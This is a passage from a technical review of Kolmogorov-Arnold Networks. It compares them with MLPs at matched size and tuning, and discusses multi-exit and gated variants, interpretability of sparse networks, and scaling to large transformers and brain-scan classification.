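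### Letting training choose the depth

The user still sets the depth of all these networks in advance. An unnecessary layer can spoil the formula even if every other choice is right, because the network may spread one function over two layers. For example, it may represent sin x as h(g(x)), where neither g nor h is a recognisable curve.

Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Multi-Exit Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, gave each layer its own output, called an exit. The first exit adds up one curve for each input, the next uses two layers of curves, and so on. All exits try to predict the same quantity, and training minimises a weighted average of their errors,

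Σ_k w_k L_k, with Σ_k w_k = 1.

If an early exit predicts as well as a later one, the user can discard the layers after the early exit. The exits also help training because the error signal reaches the early layers directly instead of passing back through the whole network.

On sin(2πx₁²) sin(4πx₂²), a standard [2,3,2,1] KAN had an RMSE of 0.023. In the version with exits, the final exit had an RMSE of 0.007, and the middle exit, a shallower model, had 0.0045. On nine of ten Feynman equations, networks with exits had lower errors than standard networks, and on five the best exit was not the last. The comparison slightly favours the networks with exits, because it uses whichever of three exits did best on the test data.

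The chosen depths may not be the smallest possible either. For the Feynman equations, the researchers switched off the two earliest exits. The method therefore could not choose a two-layer network for velocity addition or for 1/(1 + ab), although Liu and colleagues had found two-layer graphs for both.

The weights w_k can also be learned. Each exit has a learnable score θ_k that a softmax turns into a weight, and the slope of the training error with respect to that score is

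w_k (L_k − Σ_j w_j L_j).

Training therefore raises the weight of any exit whose error is below the current average, and the weight tends to concentrate on one exit. This rule does not favour shallow models. All the weight went to the first exit on the aircraft-wing data and to the last exit on the superconductor data.

On the wing data, ordinary care in preparing the data and training the network made more difference than the exits did. The baseline, a standard [5,5,1] KAN, had an error of 5.9 decibels, and the best network with exits had an error of 4.9. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, by the same two researchers, reports an error of only 2.05 decibels for a standard KAN of that shape on the same dataset. For that paper, they rescaled the inputs and used validation data to decide which stage of training to keep.

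### A price for depth

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, combined exits with L0 gates on the edges and forward connections, which give each layer the original inputs and the outputs of all earlier layers. Forward connections let a network skip layers, but they add many edges. For example, they increase the number of edges in a [2,2,1,1] KAN from 7 to 13.

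This time the objective does put a price on depth. It adds β (log n/n)·C to the mean squared error, where C is the expected description length, measured as a count of nodes and edges. In a [2,2,1,1] network with exits but no forward connections, and with every edge gate open, the three exits have these costs:

| Exit | Layers before the exit | Edges into the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 2 | 2 |
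| Second | 2 nodes and 4 edges | 2 | 8 |
| Third | 3 nodes and 6 edges | 1 | 10 |

If training currently gives these exits probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, they add an expected 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8 to C. The exit probabilities themselves add 2 more, so C = 10. Moving probability from the third exit to the second lowers C, and so does closing an edge gate.

Suppose the target is sin(x + y²). The second exit needs only three edges, which carry x, y² and the sine, so three of its six edge gates can close and its complexity falls from 8 to 5. With 1,000 data points and β = 0.01, closing them reduces the complexity penalty by about 0.0002, which improves the objective if the mean squared error rises by less than that. Because the objective uses the squared error rather than its logarithm, changing the output's units changes the balance between error and complexity, and the user has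 to choose β again.

Bagrow and Bongard trained this network on the same target. Without gates, exits or forward connections, none of the curves looked like a part of the formula. With edge gates alone, the first layer learned x and y², but the sine was spread over the remaining two layers. Adding either exits or forward connections to the gates let the network find the right depth.

They then tested all eight combinations of the three features on ten standard formulas, two chaotic systems and two real datasets. Gates alone made networks smaller but less accurate on all ten formulas. Gates with exits did best on average. On the Ikeda map, that combination needed 16 edges where the standard KAN used 48, with no loss of accuracy. On the concrete data, the network with all three features had an error of 4.87 megapascals with 64 edges, compared with 4.91 megapascals and 351 edges for the standard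 KAN. The food chain was again an exception, because networks with gates often predicted it less accurately.

To rank the combinations, the researchers gave each a single score for its trade-off between error, number of edges and depth, with the best on each task scoring 1. Gates alone averaged 0.12, exits alone 0.72, and gates with exits 0.98. The score exaggerates the failure of gates alone, because they cannot reduce depth without exits or forward connections. Their lower accuracy on all ten formulas is better evidence that removing edges is not enough.

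The method still requires the user to set β, the starting shape and the initial state of the gates, and its results can vary with the seed. Bagrow and Bongard left symbolic regression to future work, so their experiments show that the method produces smaller networks, but not whether it produces better formulas.

### The network or the dictionary?

Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert introduced the equation learner (EQL) in 2016, before modern KANs. Its nodes apply named functions to weighted sums of their inputs. Other researchers later added L0 gates and safer forms of division. The gains of the newer methods might therefore come mostly from the dictionary of functions and the gates rather than from the KAN.

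*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* includes an experiment that partly answers the question. The researchers trained one version with gated splines and no dictionary, and another with the dictionary and no splines, using the same objective for both. The second version resembles an EQL network. The table gives median R² on test data and, in brackets, the percentage of active edges that a single named function can match.

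| Data | Splines only | Dictionary only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-wing noise | 0.886 (6.5%) | 0.908 (20.9%) | 0.912 (22.4%) |
| Concrete strength | 0.793 (0%) | 0.898 (76.4%) | 0.894 (77.8%) |
| Power-plant output | 0.924 (0%) | 0.937 (27.6%) | 0.937 (35.5%) |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.658 (0%) | 0.665 (21.5%) | 0.682 (19.4%) |

The dictionary accounts for nearly all the improvement in symbolic fidelity, and for most of the improvement in accuracy on three of the four datasets. Splines add a little accuracy on the aircraft-wing noise and superconductor datasets, where every full network kept some of them. Across all fidelity settings, the version without splines scored higher than the full version in 18 of 24 comparisons.

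Results on the standard formulas suggest the same. Of 100 full networks with one hidden layer, 71 had closed all their splines by the end of training. The full version had the lower median error on six formulas, and the version without splines had the lower median error on four. Neither version had a consistent advantage in fidelity.

Even without splines, a KAN differs from an EQL network. The dictionary-only version still has a separate sum of functions on each edge, whereas an EQL network has weights on its edges and functions at its nodes. The experiment therefore shows that splines add little to readability when a good dictionary is available, but it does not test whether putting functions on edges helps.

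*Symbolic-KAN* also leaves open whether a KAN is better than an EQL network at recovering formulas. Once Faroughi and colleagues have hardened their network, each unit applies one function to a weighted sum, as an EQL node does, except that training has chosen the function. They compared it with a Chebyshev KAN and an MLP, but not with an EQL network or a symbolic regression program. A direct test would train an EQL network and a KAN with the same dictionary, gates and penalty, and count how often each recovers the true formula.

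## Comparison with equally small or sparse multilayer perceptrons

Liu and colleagues proposed KANs as an alternative to MLPs, claiming that they are more accurate and easier to interpret. Testing that claim requires two networks of equal size, but size can mean the number of connections, parameters or arithmetic operations. Researchers can also match the networks' training time or the effort spent tuning their settings. No comparison can match all of these at once, and the choice of which to match sometimes determines which network performs better.

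### What to hold equal

The smallest KAN for the worked example has the shape [2,1,1]. With cubic splines and a grid size of 3, each of its three edges has G + k = 6 spline coefficients, which makes 18. An MLP with three connections has a single hidden node and computes

a·σ(bx + cy + d) + e.

This output is constant along every line on which bx + cy is constant, so no choice of the five constants brings it close to exp(sin(πx) + y²). If the limit is 18 parameters instead, the MLP can have four hidden nodes, for a total of 17 parameters.

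Even the number of parameters depends on who is counting. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, count G + k + 3 parameters for each KAN edge and one for each node that receives edges, because an edge has more trainable numbers than its spline coefficients. They also count the arithmetic. An MLP connection takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, while a KAN edge takes

9k(G + 1.5k) + 2G − 2.5k + 3,

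or 204 for this network. The table shows how large an MLP each rule allows.

| Held equal | The [2,1,1] KAN | Hidden nodes in the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3 | 1 |
| Spline coefficients against MLP parameters | 18 | 4 |
| All parameters, as Yu and colleagues count them | 29 | 7 |
| Arithmetic operations, without the fixed nonlinear functions | 612 | about 100 |

The last row reflects how Liu and colleagues' software evaluates splines. At most four cubic basis functions are nonzero at any input, so a program that evaluated only those could skip much of the computation.

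The appropriate rule for matching network sizes depends on the purpose. The number of parameters may matter most when data is scarce, and computing time when the computer is slow. For someone trying to understand the network, the number of separate things to look at matters more than either. A reader can look at a curve with six coefficients as one thing, but has to combine the effects of six weights in an MLP.

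### Equal parameters and equal arithmetic

Yu and colleagues trained KANs and MLPs of many sizes on 28 datasets and compared the best score each kind reached within a given budget. Because a KAN edge uses more of that budget than an MLP edge, the KANs had at most 16 nodes per hidden layer, while the MLPs for images, sound, text and tabular data had 32 to 1,024.

| Data | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
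| Tabular data | 8 | MLP better on six, KAN on one, one about equal |
| Images | 8 | MLP better on all |
| Sound | 2 | MLP better on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP better on one; on the other, KAN slightly ahead at equal parameters and MLP at equal arithmetic |
| Values of known formulas | 8 | At equal parameters, KAN better on seven; at equal arithmetic, KAN on two and MLP on one |

The eight formulas came from Liu and colleagues' set of special functions, so the result at equal parameter counts supports the original paper. But Yu and colleagues measured only how closely each network predicted the formulas' values. They did not prune the networks or extract formulas from them.

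The researchers' procedure has weaknesses, though most do not favour MLPs. They recorded the best test score at any point in training, which inflates the scores of both networks. On the image data, they tried 48 combinations of width, grid size and spline degree for KANs at each depth, against 12 combinations of width and nonlinear function for MLPs, so the KANs had more chances of getting a high score by luck. On tabular data, the MLPs had normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network, and the KANs did not, though the researchers tried wider spline ranges for the KANs to compensate.

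One experiment replaced the fixed nonlinear function in MLPs with learnable splines. These MLPs matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas. They also caught up on the two tabular datasets where ordinary MLPs had been behind, but on images the splines barely helped. Using a separate spline for every connection instead of one for each node made no significant difference. The accuracy advantage of KANs therefore seems to come from learning the curves, with little added by placing them on edges.

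In their critical assessment *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024, revised September 2025) conclude that KANs beat MLPs only in symbolic regression. They report an average accuracy of 77.9% for KANs and 85.9% for MLPs on images, and nearly equal averages on tabular data. On formulas, the average RMSE is 0.0012 for KANs and 0.0074 for MLPs. These averages come from Yu and colleagues, so they are not an independent result.

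Hou and colleagues suggest that splines suit mathematical formulas because both are smooth, whereas images have sharp edges and textures. This is plausible and agrees with the experiment on spline MLPs. They also write that KANs let researchers extract formulas "in ways that conventional neural architectures cannot match". The error scores cannot support that claim, because they come from a test by Yu and colleagues that Hou and colleagues call symbolic regression but that measures prediction.

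### Equal time and equal tuning

A KAN may also look better because nobody tuned the MLP. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (Hashimoto, Murata and Ogiwara, 2026) examined this in more than a thousand training runs. A Skyrmion is a stable lump in a field, which physicists use to model particles in atomic nuclei. The network represents the field and training lowers the field's energy, so the network that reaches the lower energy has the better solution.

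The main comparison covered KANs and two kinds of MLP, each trained at 24 combinations of width and depth with five seeds per combination. One kind of MLP used the hyperbolic tangent as its fixed activation function, and the other used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In further runs, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was tuned, or training was stopped after a fixed time. The table gives the mean energies.

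| Comparison | KAN | MLP with tanh | MLP with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same learning rate, best of 24 shapes | 2.35705 | 2.35794 | 2.35720 |
| Learning rate tuned for each network | 2.35700 | 2.35743 | 2.35705 |
| 30 seconds of training | 2.35722 | 2.35781 | 2.35712 |
| 120 seconds of training | 2.35703 | 2.35711 | 2.35699 |

With the default settings, the KAN was clearly ahead of the MLP with tanh. Changing the MLP's activation function to GELU removed about five sixths of the difference, and tuning the learning rates left a gap of only 0.00005, though the KAN in this last comparison had 1.6 times as many parameters as the MLP. With 30 seconds of training, the GELU network was ahead because it took 21 to 23 seconds to complete a thousand training steps, while a KAN took 31 to 118 seconds. After 120 seconds, the two were too close to separate. All three networks did best at the highest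 learning rate tested, so higher rates might change the order again.

KANs did keep some advantage between about 400 and 10,000 parameters, where their best energies were lower than those of GELU networks of the same size. Hashimoto and colleagues also set a harder task, in which the network had to form a Skyrmion from three randomly placed lumps. A KAN with 7,920 parameters succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, and an MLP with 7,444 parameters succeeded in 13. If the two were equally reliable, a difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, without correcting for the several comparisons the researchers made. With about 13,000 parameters each, the KAN succeeded 17 times and the MLP 16 times.

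Other comparisons at equal size have had mixed results. *Contrastive-KAN* (2025) found that KANs detected intrusions into computer networks better than MLPs with the same number of parameters, but that MLPs were easier to tune because making them wider usually helped. *KAN we improve on HEP classification tasks?* (2024) compared the two on sorting particle collisions into two classes, and found that MLPs did better at very low parameter counts and that the two were about equal above roughly 1,000 parameters. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) found no consistent advantage for KAN-type layers over strong MLPs in a benchmark with ten seeds.

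MLPs with equal parameter counts can also differ in depth and width, which affects the comparison. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) first compared each network at its best settings. The MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, though it was also much larger and slower to train. When the researchers shrank the MLP to a size comparable to the KAN's, the best versions kept all 11 hidden layers but made them narrower. Comparing the KAN with a small, shallow MLP would therefore have underestimated how well a small MLP can perform.

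Many published comparisons do not match the networks on parameter count, computation or any other measure. Kucherenko and Shah compared a KAN with 195 parameters on the worked example with an MLP that had 15,501, and their errors were nearly equal (0.0042 and 0.0044). *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Applied to Materials Property Prediction* (2026) reports that KANs rivalled deep MLPs with 100 times as many parameters. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), by contrast, KANs used substantially more parameters and computation, and were more accurate on 9 of 12 tabular datasets. Results like the first two show that a small KAN is sufficient for the task, but only training a small MLP could show that it is not.

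### The shrinking knot network

Liu and colleagues reported that, on the knot data, their small KAN was more accurate than DeepMind's MLP, which by their count had 300,000 parameters. In May 2024, within days of the KAN preprint, Humphrey Shi's laboratory at Georgia Tech (SHI-Labs) published a rebuttal online called *CompactNet*. It is a lightly modified copy of DeepMind's code that trains smaller MLPs on the same data.

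| Network | Nodes in each hidden layer | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MLP, as first reported | 300, 300, 300 | 190,214 | 78% |
| The same MLP, trained again by SHI-Labs | 300, 300, 300 | 190,214 | 81.4% |
| Smaller MLP | 50, 50 | 4,164 | 87.2% |
| Smaller MLP | 5, 5 | 204 | 82.2% |
| Smaller MLP, new seed and longer training | 3, 3 | 122 | 81.6% |
| Smaller MLP, different training method | 2 | 78 | 80.9% |
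| Liu and colleagues' KAN | 1 | about 200 | 81.6% |

Retraining the large MLP closed nearly all of the gap. An MLP of about the KAN's size did slightly better than the KAN, and a larger one with two layers of 50 nodes did better by more than five percentage points. DeepMind's network had been far bigger than the task required, though it was smaller than Liu and colleagues had said. Their figure of 300,000 parameters roughly fits a network with four hidden layers of 300 nodes, but the network in the code has only three.

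The results for the smallest networks warrant some caution. With the original seed and training limit, the MLP with 122 parameters reached only 77.7%, and SHI-Labs got it to 81.6% by changing both. Reporting the best of many seeds overstates what a network usually achieves, and this applies equally to the KAN's single score.

Liu and colleagues replied in a note to their table of results that SHI-Labs had found an MLP with only 60 parameters that reaches 80%, in work they describe as public but unpublished. The smallest network that SHI-Labs lists has 78 parameters. Liu and colleagues welcomed the finding as good news for science, because it suggests that many scientific problems need only a small network of either kind. That conclusion is fair, but in drawing it they give up the argument that the KAN's small size was special. They still begin the same note by saying that KANs can be more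 accurate than MLPs while using far fewer parameters.

*KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* reports a test in which a KAN with about 100 parameters solved a differential equation with a squared error 100 times lower than that of an MLP with about 10,000. The paper adds that the comparison may be unfair to MLPs because the true solution was a short formula. It also reports that KANs usually train ten times more slowly than MLPs with the same number of parameters, and recommends MLPs for anyone who needs fast training.

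The KAN's plot also showed which invariants mattered, but DeepMind had already identified a similar set with its MLP. SHI-Labs retrained the MLP with two layers of five nodes, using only the most important inputs. This MLP reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the KAN restricted to three inputs.

### Learned curves on the nodes

None of these scores measures how easy a network is to read, and the original comparison was also uneven in that respect. For the Feynman equations, Liu and colleagues trained some KANs with a sparsity penalty and pruned them, but left every connection in the MLPs. A pruned KAN with six edges is easier to follow than an unpruned MLP with dozens of connections, but the difference could come from the curves on the edges, the pruning, or both.

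One of their own experiments partly separates these causes. It uses a learnable activation network (LAN), which has ordinary weights on its connections and a learnable spline at each node. A LAN therefore has the learned curves of a KAN but keeps them on the nodes, as in an MLP, rather than on the edges. It also needs fewer parameters than a KAN of the same shape, because a layer of N nodes has N splines instead of N².

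Liu and colleagues trained LANs on toy functions, such as xy and the worked example, for which they had found KANs easy to read. They judged from the plots that the LANs "do not appear to be very interpretable". They argued that weights are harder to read than curves and leave the network too much freedom. From what they call preliminary results, they concluded that removing the weights seems necessary for interpretability. They also thought LANs were less accurate than KANs but more accurate than MLPs. Yu and colleagues, however, later found spline MLPs at least as accurate as KANs.

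The function x² + y² shows what this freedom means. A single KAN layer has one edge from x and one from y, so it has to put a parabola on each. A LAN can apply its parabolas to mixtures of the inputs, because

x² + y² = (x cos θ + y sin θ)² + (y cos θ − x sin θ)²

for every angle θ. At θ = 0 the plot shows x² and y². At 45° it shows the squares of two mixtures, and a reader might not notice that x and y make separate contributions.

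A sparsity penalty could remove this particular freedom. The absolute values of the four weights sum to 2(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which is 2 when θ = 0 and about 2.8 when θ = 45°. An L1 penalty on the weights would therefore favour the readable version, provided something stops the network from shrinking all its weights and stretching its splines to compensate. Liu and colleagues mention no such penalty when describing the LAN experiment. A KAN does not fully avoid the problem either, since with two layers it can form the same mixtures by putting straight lines on its first edges.

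A sparse LAN could also be nearly as simple as a KAN. For exp(sin(πx) + y²), a [2,2,1,1] LAN could compute sin(πx) at one node, y² at another and the exponential of their sum at a third. It would need three curves, as the KAN does, and five nonzero weights. The LANs in Liu and colleagues' experiment did not take such readable forms when trained. Whether they would do so under a suitable penalty remains untested.

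### Reading a sparse multilayer perceptron

There is some evidence that people can read ordinary MLPs once they are sparse, and part of it comes from Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the first KAN paper. A year before that paper, they and Eric Gan described brain-inspired modular training in *Seeing is Believing* (2023).

The method assigns each node of an MLP a position in space. As *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains, it combines three ideas:

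- An L1 penalty shrinks the weights.
- A further penalty makes long connections cost more than short ones.
- Swapping the positions of nodes lets the network shorten its strong connections.

Nodes that work together tend to end up near each other, so separate parts of a calculation appear as separate parts of the drawing.

The researchers trained such networks on several formulas, and drawings of the networks showed how the formulas were built. For example, if one output depends only on x₁ and x₂ and another only on x₃ and x₄, the network can split into two unconnected pieces. The drawings also showed features shared by several outputs and functions composed of simpler ones. The networks still fit reasonably well with few connections left. Liu, Gan and Tegmark recommended the method as a supplement to symbolic regression, which they said either "succeeds gloriously or fails miserably". Later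 researchers gave almost the same reason for preferring KANs.

This is interpretability in the second of the three senses, seeing how the inputs combine. It does not yield a formula, because the blue and red lines that mark positive and negative weights do not show whether a group of nodes computes a sine or a square. A KAN's plots can show that directly. There is also evidence that KANs sometimes show the structure more clearly, as in the majority-vote task of *KAN 2.0*.

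Direct comparisons of the plots are rare, and the one in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Neural Networks for High-Entropy Alloys Design* (2024) is unfair. The researchers trained KANs and MLPs with the same number of layers and nodes, then plotted the function on selected connections of each. For the MLP, they applied the fixed nonlinear function to the weight and bias of a single connection. With ReLU, this always gives a flat line joined to a sloping one, whatever the network has learned. In an MLP, a node applies the nonlinear function only after adding all its inputs, so the shape of a learned curve appears in the combined output of several nodes, which is what a fair plot would show.

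In the same paper's regression task, the KAN had 22,156 parameters and the MLP 32,833. The KAN had the lower error on training data, but the MLP had the lower error on test data, with a mean squared error of 15.9 compared with the KAN's 20.7. Even if the KAN's curves look more informative, they describe the network that predicted new data less well.

No published study appears to have pruned an MLP to the same sparsity as a KAN and then tried to extract formulas from both. Nor does anyone seem to have asked people who did not build the networks to interpret them. In the studies above, the researchers judged which plots were easier to read, and they usually knew the formula in advance.

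### An experiment at equal sparsity

An experiment to settle the matter would need to compare KANs, MLPs, and LANs with splines on their nodes. It would train each network with a sparsity penalty suited to its design and then prune it. Each would get the same computing time for choosing its settings, including the MLP's fixed activation function, which strongly affected the Skyrmion results. The test formulas should include some that do not suit splines and additions, such as those with products or sudden jumps, and some of the data should contain noise.

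No single rule for equal size would be fair, as the [2,1,1] example showed. Researchers could instead prune each network step by step, recording its error and the numbers of remaining connections and parameters after each step. If KANs had lower errors than MLPs at equal numbers of connections but not at equal numbers of parameters, each KAN edge would simply be replacing several MLP connections.

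Extracting a formula from an MLP takes an extra step. If several hidden nodes receive only x after pruning, the software can add up their contributions to a node in the next layer and match the resulting curve in x to a function library, as it does for a KAN edge. But an MLP may need several nodes in the next layer to build the exponential in exp(sin(πx) + y²), and each could receive a different curve in x, whereas the KAN has one sine. Adding a narrow layer of nodes that only sum their inputs would let the MLP represent sin(πx) + y² as a single number. The experiment should test MLPs with and without this layer.

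The matching would have to be automatic, with the same library for every network and at least dozens of seeds, so that the researchers could count how often each method recovers the exact formula. The pattern of results would then identify the cause:

| Result | Likely reason for the readability |
|---|---|
| Sparse MLPs recover as many formulas as KANs | pruning |
| LANs match KANs, but MLPs do not | learned curves, wherever they are |
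| KANs do better than both | curves on the edges |

In a second part, scientists who had not seen the formulas would each receive plots of one kind of network, assigned at random, and answer questions with known answers. These could cover which inputs matter, whether two inputs contribute separately, and how the output would change if one input doubled. The researchers would record accuracy and time. A control group would get only graphs of the network's predictions. If that group did equally well, seeing the edges and nodes would have added nothing.

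## Many inputs and larger networks

Most of the formulas so far came from networks with fewer than twenty inputs and a handful of nodes. Photographs, brain scans and text need far more. To get a formula from such data, a user has to train a large KAN, prune it until it is small, and then be able to read what remains. A network may train well but be hard to prune, or it may lose nine tenths of its edges and still produce a formula that fills a page.

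### Why separate curves are slow to compute

Graphics processors (GPUs), which train most neural networks, work fastest when they apply one operation to many numbers at once. An MLP layer suits them because it is a matrix multiplication followed by the same fixed function at every node. A KAN layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 edges, each with its own curve. Liu and colleagues give this as a major reason KANs are slow, since the processor cannot send a large batch of data through a single function.

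Splines add a second delay because the usual method builds cubic B-splines in rounds, and each round cannot start until the previous one finishes. The rounds go from flat steps to straight-sided bumps, then to quadratic and finally cubic ones.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues estimated that KANs train about ten times more slowly than MLPs with the same number of parameters. They admitted they had not tried hard to make their software efficient and regarded the slowness as an engineering problem.

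According to *KAN 2.0*, training a [4,100,100,100,1] network for 100 steps used to take an entire day on a CPU. After the researchers revised the software, it took 20 seconds on a CPU, or less than one second on a GPU. One revision stopped the software from copying the inputs for every edge, which cut memory use by a factor of about N for layers of N nodes. Another turned off the code for named functions, which processes edges one at a time. Users need that code again to name the curves, so the final stage remains slow for a large network.

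Others have sped up the splines or replaced them. *Scalability Analysis of Distributed Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Training on High-Performance Computing Systems* (Chen, García-Self and Quesada Barriuso, 2026) describes MatrixKAN, which turns the rounds of spline calculation into matrix multiplications and runs up to about 40 times faster than the reference software. That figure is for high-degree splines, and cubic splines gain less because they need only a few rounds. *PolyKAN* (2025) uses Chebyshev polynomials and trains 1.4 to 12 times faster than a version built from general GPU tools, with the same accuracy.

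In *Concurrent training methods for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, Polar and Poluektov (2025) change the training method instead. They use the Newton–Kaczmarz method, in which each parameter update depends on the previous one, and speed it up by training models on separate parts of the data and merging them. They cite earlier research in which KANs trained with this method were more accurate than MLPs and trained faster. These speed-ups have different baselines, so one cannot combine them into a new figure to replace the factor of ten. But that factor clearly reflects the software of 2024 rather than a fixed property of KANs.

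Chen and colleagues divided the training among several GPUs. Forty passes through 100,000 data points took 15 minutes on one GPU and two and a half minutes on eight, a speed-up of 5.97, which they consider typical of neural networks. The target function was x² + y², which needs only two edges, and their largest network had 21,542 parameters. The experiment shows that KAN training can be shared among GPUs, but it provides little evidence about networks with millions of parameters.

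### Sharing curves in an image model

The best-known large KAN is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models and many image models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, and MLP layers, which process each part separately. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, replaced the MLP layers of an image model with KAN layers. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and compared its accuracy with published results for other models:

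| Model size | MLP layers | Ordinary KAN layers | KAN layers with shared curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 72.2% | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| Small | 79.8% | 62.9% | 81.2% |
| Base | 81.8% | training failed | 82.3% |

Ordinary KAN layers more than doubled the number of parameters and did much worse than MLP layers. The version with shared curves was the most accurate at every size, but its lead over MLPs shrank from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points as the models grew. This version also had a newer initialization for the attention layers, which may account for part of its lead.

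Yang and Wang made three changes to the ordinary KAN layer. They replaced the spline with a ratio of polynomials,

F(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + a₅x⁵) / (1 + |b₁x + … + b₄x⁴|),

which takes 21 arithmetic operations to evaluate, compared with 204 for a cubic spline with a grid size of 3. They also chose starting values that keep signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. With random starting coefficients, the tiny model's accuracy was only 53.2%.

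The third change was to divide the inputs of each layer into eight groups. All edges from one group share a curve, and each edge keeps only a single number of its own:

φ_{j,i}(x) = w_{j,i} · F_{g(i)}(x),

where g(i) is the group of input i. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 edges. An ordinary KAN needs a separate curve for each, while this version needs eight. The software evaluates one curve per input and leaves the rest to an ordinary matrix multiplication.

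Yang and Wang describe the result as "a specialized MLP", and they can start training from the weights of an existing transformer's MLP layers. The layer has learned curves at its nodes and numbers on its connections, so it closely resembles the learnable activation networks that Liu and colleagues found hard to read. An input can no longer send a sine to one node and a parabola to another, because its outgoing curves differ only by a factor. If x and y are in the same group, no single node can receive sin(πx) + y². After plotting all eight curves, a reader would still have 589,824 weights to interpret.

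Even with sharing, training was slow at first. Raffel and Chen (2025), in *FlashKAT*, found that each training step took 102 to 123 times as long for the new transformer as for one with MLPs, although the two needed nearly the same amount of arithmetic. Increasing the arithmetic for the curves eightfold did not change the time, so arithmetic was not what slowed training.

The delay came from memory, much of it because of the shared coefficients. In one test, about 155 million values contributed to the training updates of just 80 coefficients, and the processor spent most of its time waiting to add them to the same few totals. Raffel and Chen reorganised the calculation to add up contributions in blocks first. This made training 72 to 86.5 times faster, though the model still processes 27% to 30% fewer images per second than a standard transformer. Large KAN-type networks are therefore practical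 to train, but this one gets its speed by giving up the separate curves that make a small KAN readable.

### How long the formula gets

Suppose every curve in a trained, ordinary KAN matches a named function. In a fully connected [10,10,1] network, 100 edges lead to the hidden nodes and 10 lead to the output. The formula is a sum of ten outer functions, each applied to a sum of ten inner functions, so it contains 110 named functions. With four constants per function, it has 440 constants, or up to 321 after merging redundant ones. A typical term in Liu and colleagues' formulas, such as 0.85 arctan(0.94p + 0.13), takes about 22 characters. At that length per function, the whole formula would take about 2,400 characters, or most of a printed page.

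If pruning leaves five edges, four inputs might lead to one hidden node, which gives

y = g( f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₄(x₄) ).

The formula with five curves has at most 15 independent constants and fits on one line. It is also much more likely to be correct than the formula with 110 curves. If the software names each curve correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right 95% of the time but all 110 right only 33% of the time.

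Extra layers lengthen the formula much faster than they add edges. Each node in one hidden layer feeds every node in the next, so its expression appears many times in the full formula.

| Network | Edges | Functions in the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| [10,10,1], pruned to five edges | 5 | 5 |
| [10,10,1] | 110 | 110 |
| [10,10,10,1] | 210 | 1,110 |
| [10,10,10,10,1] | 310 | 11,110 |
| [4,100,100,100,1] | 20,500 | 5,010,100 |

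The last row is the network that now completes 100 training steps in under a second. Defining each hidden node once and referring to it by name would reduce the network's five million functions to 20,500, but the reader would have to keep track of 300 intermediate quantities. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that even if every curve is readable by itself, the combined effect becomes hard to follow, and that a KAN may remain interpretable only when it is fairly small.

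### Removing inputs

When many inputs are irrelevant, removing those with low attribution scores can shorten the formula considerably. For example, reducing a [100,10,1] network to [5,10,1] cuts the number of edges from 1,010 to 60.

*KAN 2.0* gives a 100-input example, y = Σ x_i²/2^i, in which the five inputs that the user keeps stand out from the rest. The formula has no gap after the fifth input, because each coefficient is half the previous one. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, an exact network with one edge per input gives input i a score of 0.866/2^i. The fifth input then scores 0.054, the sixth 0.027 and the seventh 0.014. A threshold of 0.03 would keep five inputs, 0.02 would keep six and 0.01 would keep seven.

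Deleting the other 95 inputs also removes a useful check. A formula that uses only the first five inputs cannot have an RMSE below about 0.011, so its error will never fall to machine precision. The user therefore cannot easily tell whether the remaining error comes from the missing inputs or from a wrong function on an edge.

Input pruning also depends on each input having a fixed meaning. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Yang and Wang used, has 150,528 input values. The same pixel may show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next, so hardly any pixel is irrelevant in all of them. Brain scans are better suited to input pruning because researchers can align them so that a given position shows roughly the same tissue in every patient.

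### Importance maps for brain scans

*Interpreting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Neuroimaging* (Murthy, Radhakrishnan and Sinha, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) uses a KAN to classify brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. It produces a map of the brain positions most important to the network's classifications across the whole population, rather than a formula.

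Their method scores every edge and then follows all the paths from each input to the output. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) gives a typical formula for a score of this kind:

S_i = (1/Z) Σ_p Π |f_uv(a_u)|.

Here p runs over the paths from input i to the output, the product is over the edges in p, f_uv(a_u) is the output of the edge from node u to node v, and Z is a scaling constant. If an input has two paths, one with edge scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and the other with 0.2 and 0.5, its total before scaling is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30.

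With three hidden layers of ten nodes each, every input has 1,000 paths to the output, but the software does not have to list them. It can work backwards from the output, calculating at each node the total for all paths that start there. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Murthy and colleagues also need no further analysis of the training data once the network is trained.

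They tested the method on three public datasets with 7,428 scans in total, using both flat slices and whole volumes. The KAN classified 93.24% of test cases correctly on OASIS, 81.85% on ADNI and 91.25% on the Mendeley dataset. For the maps, they report competitive or better results on three measures:

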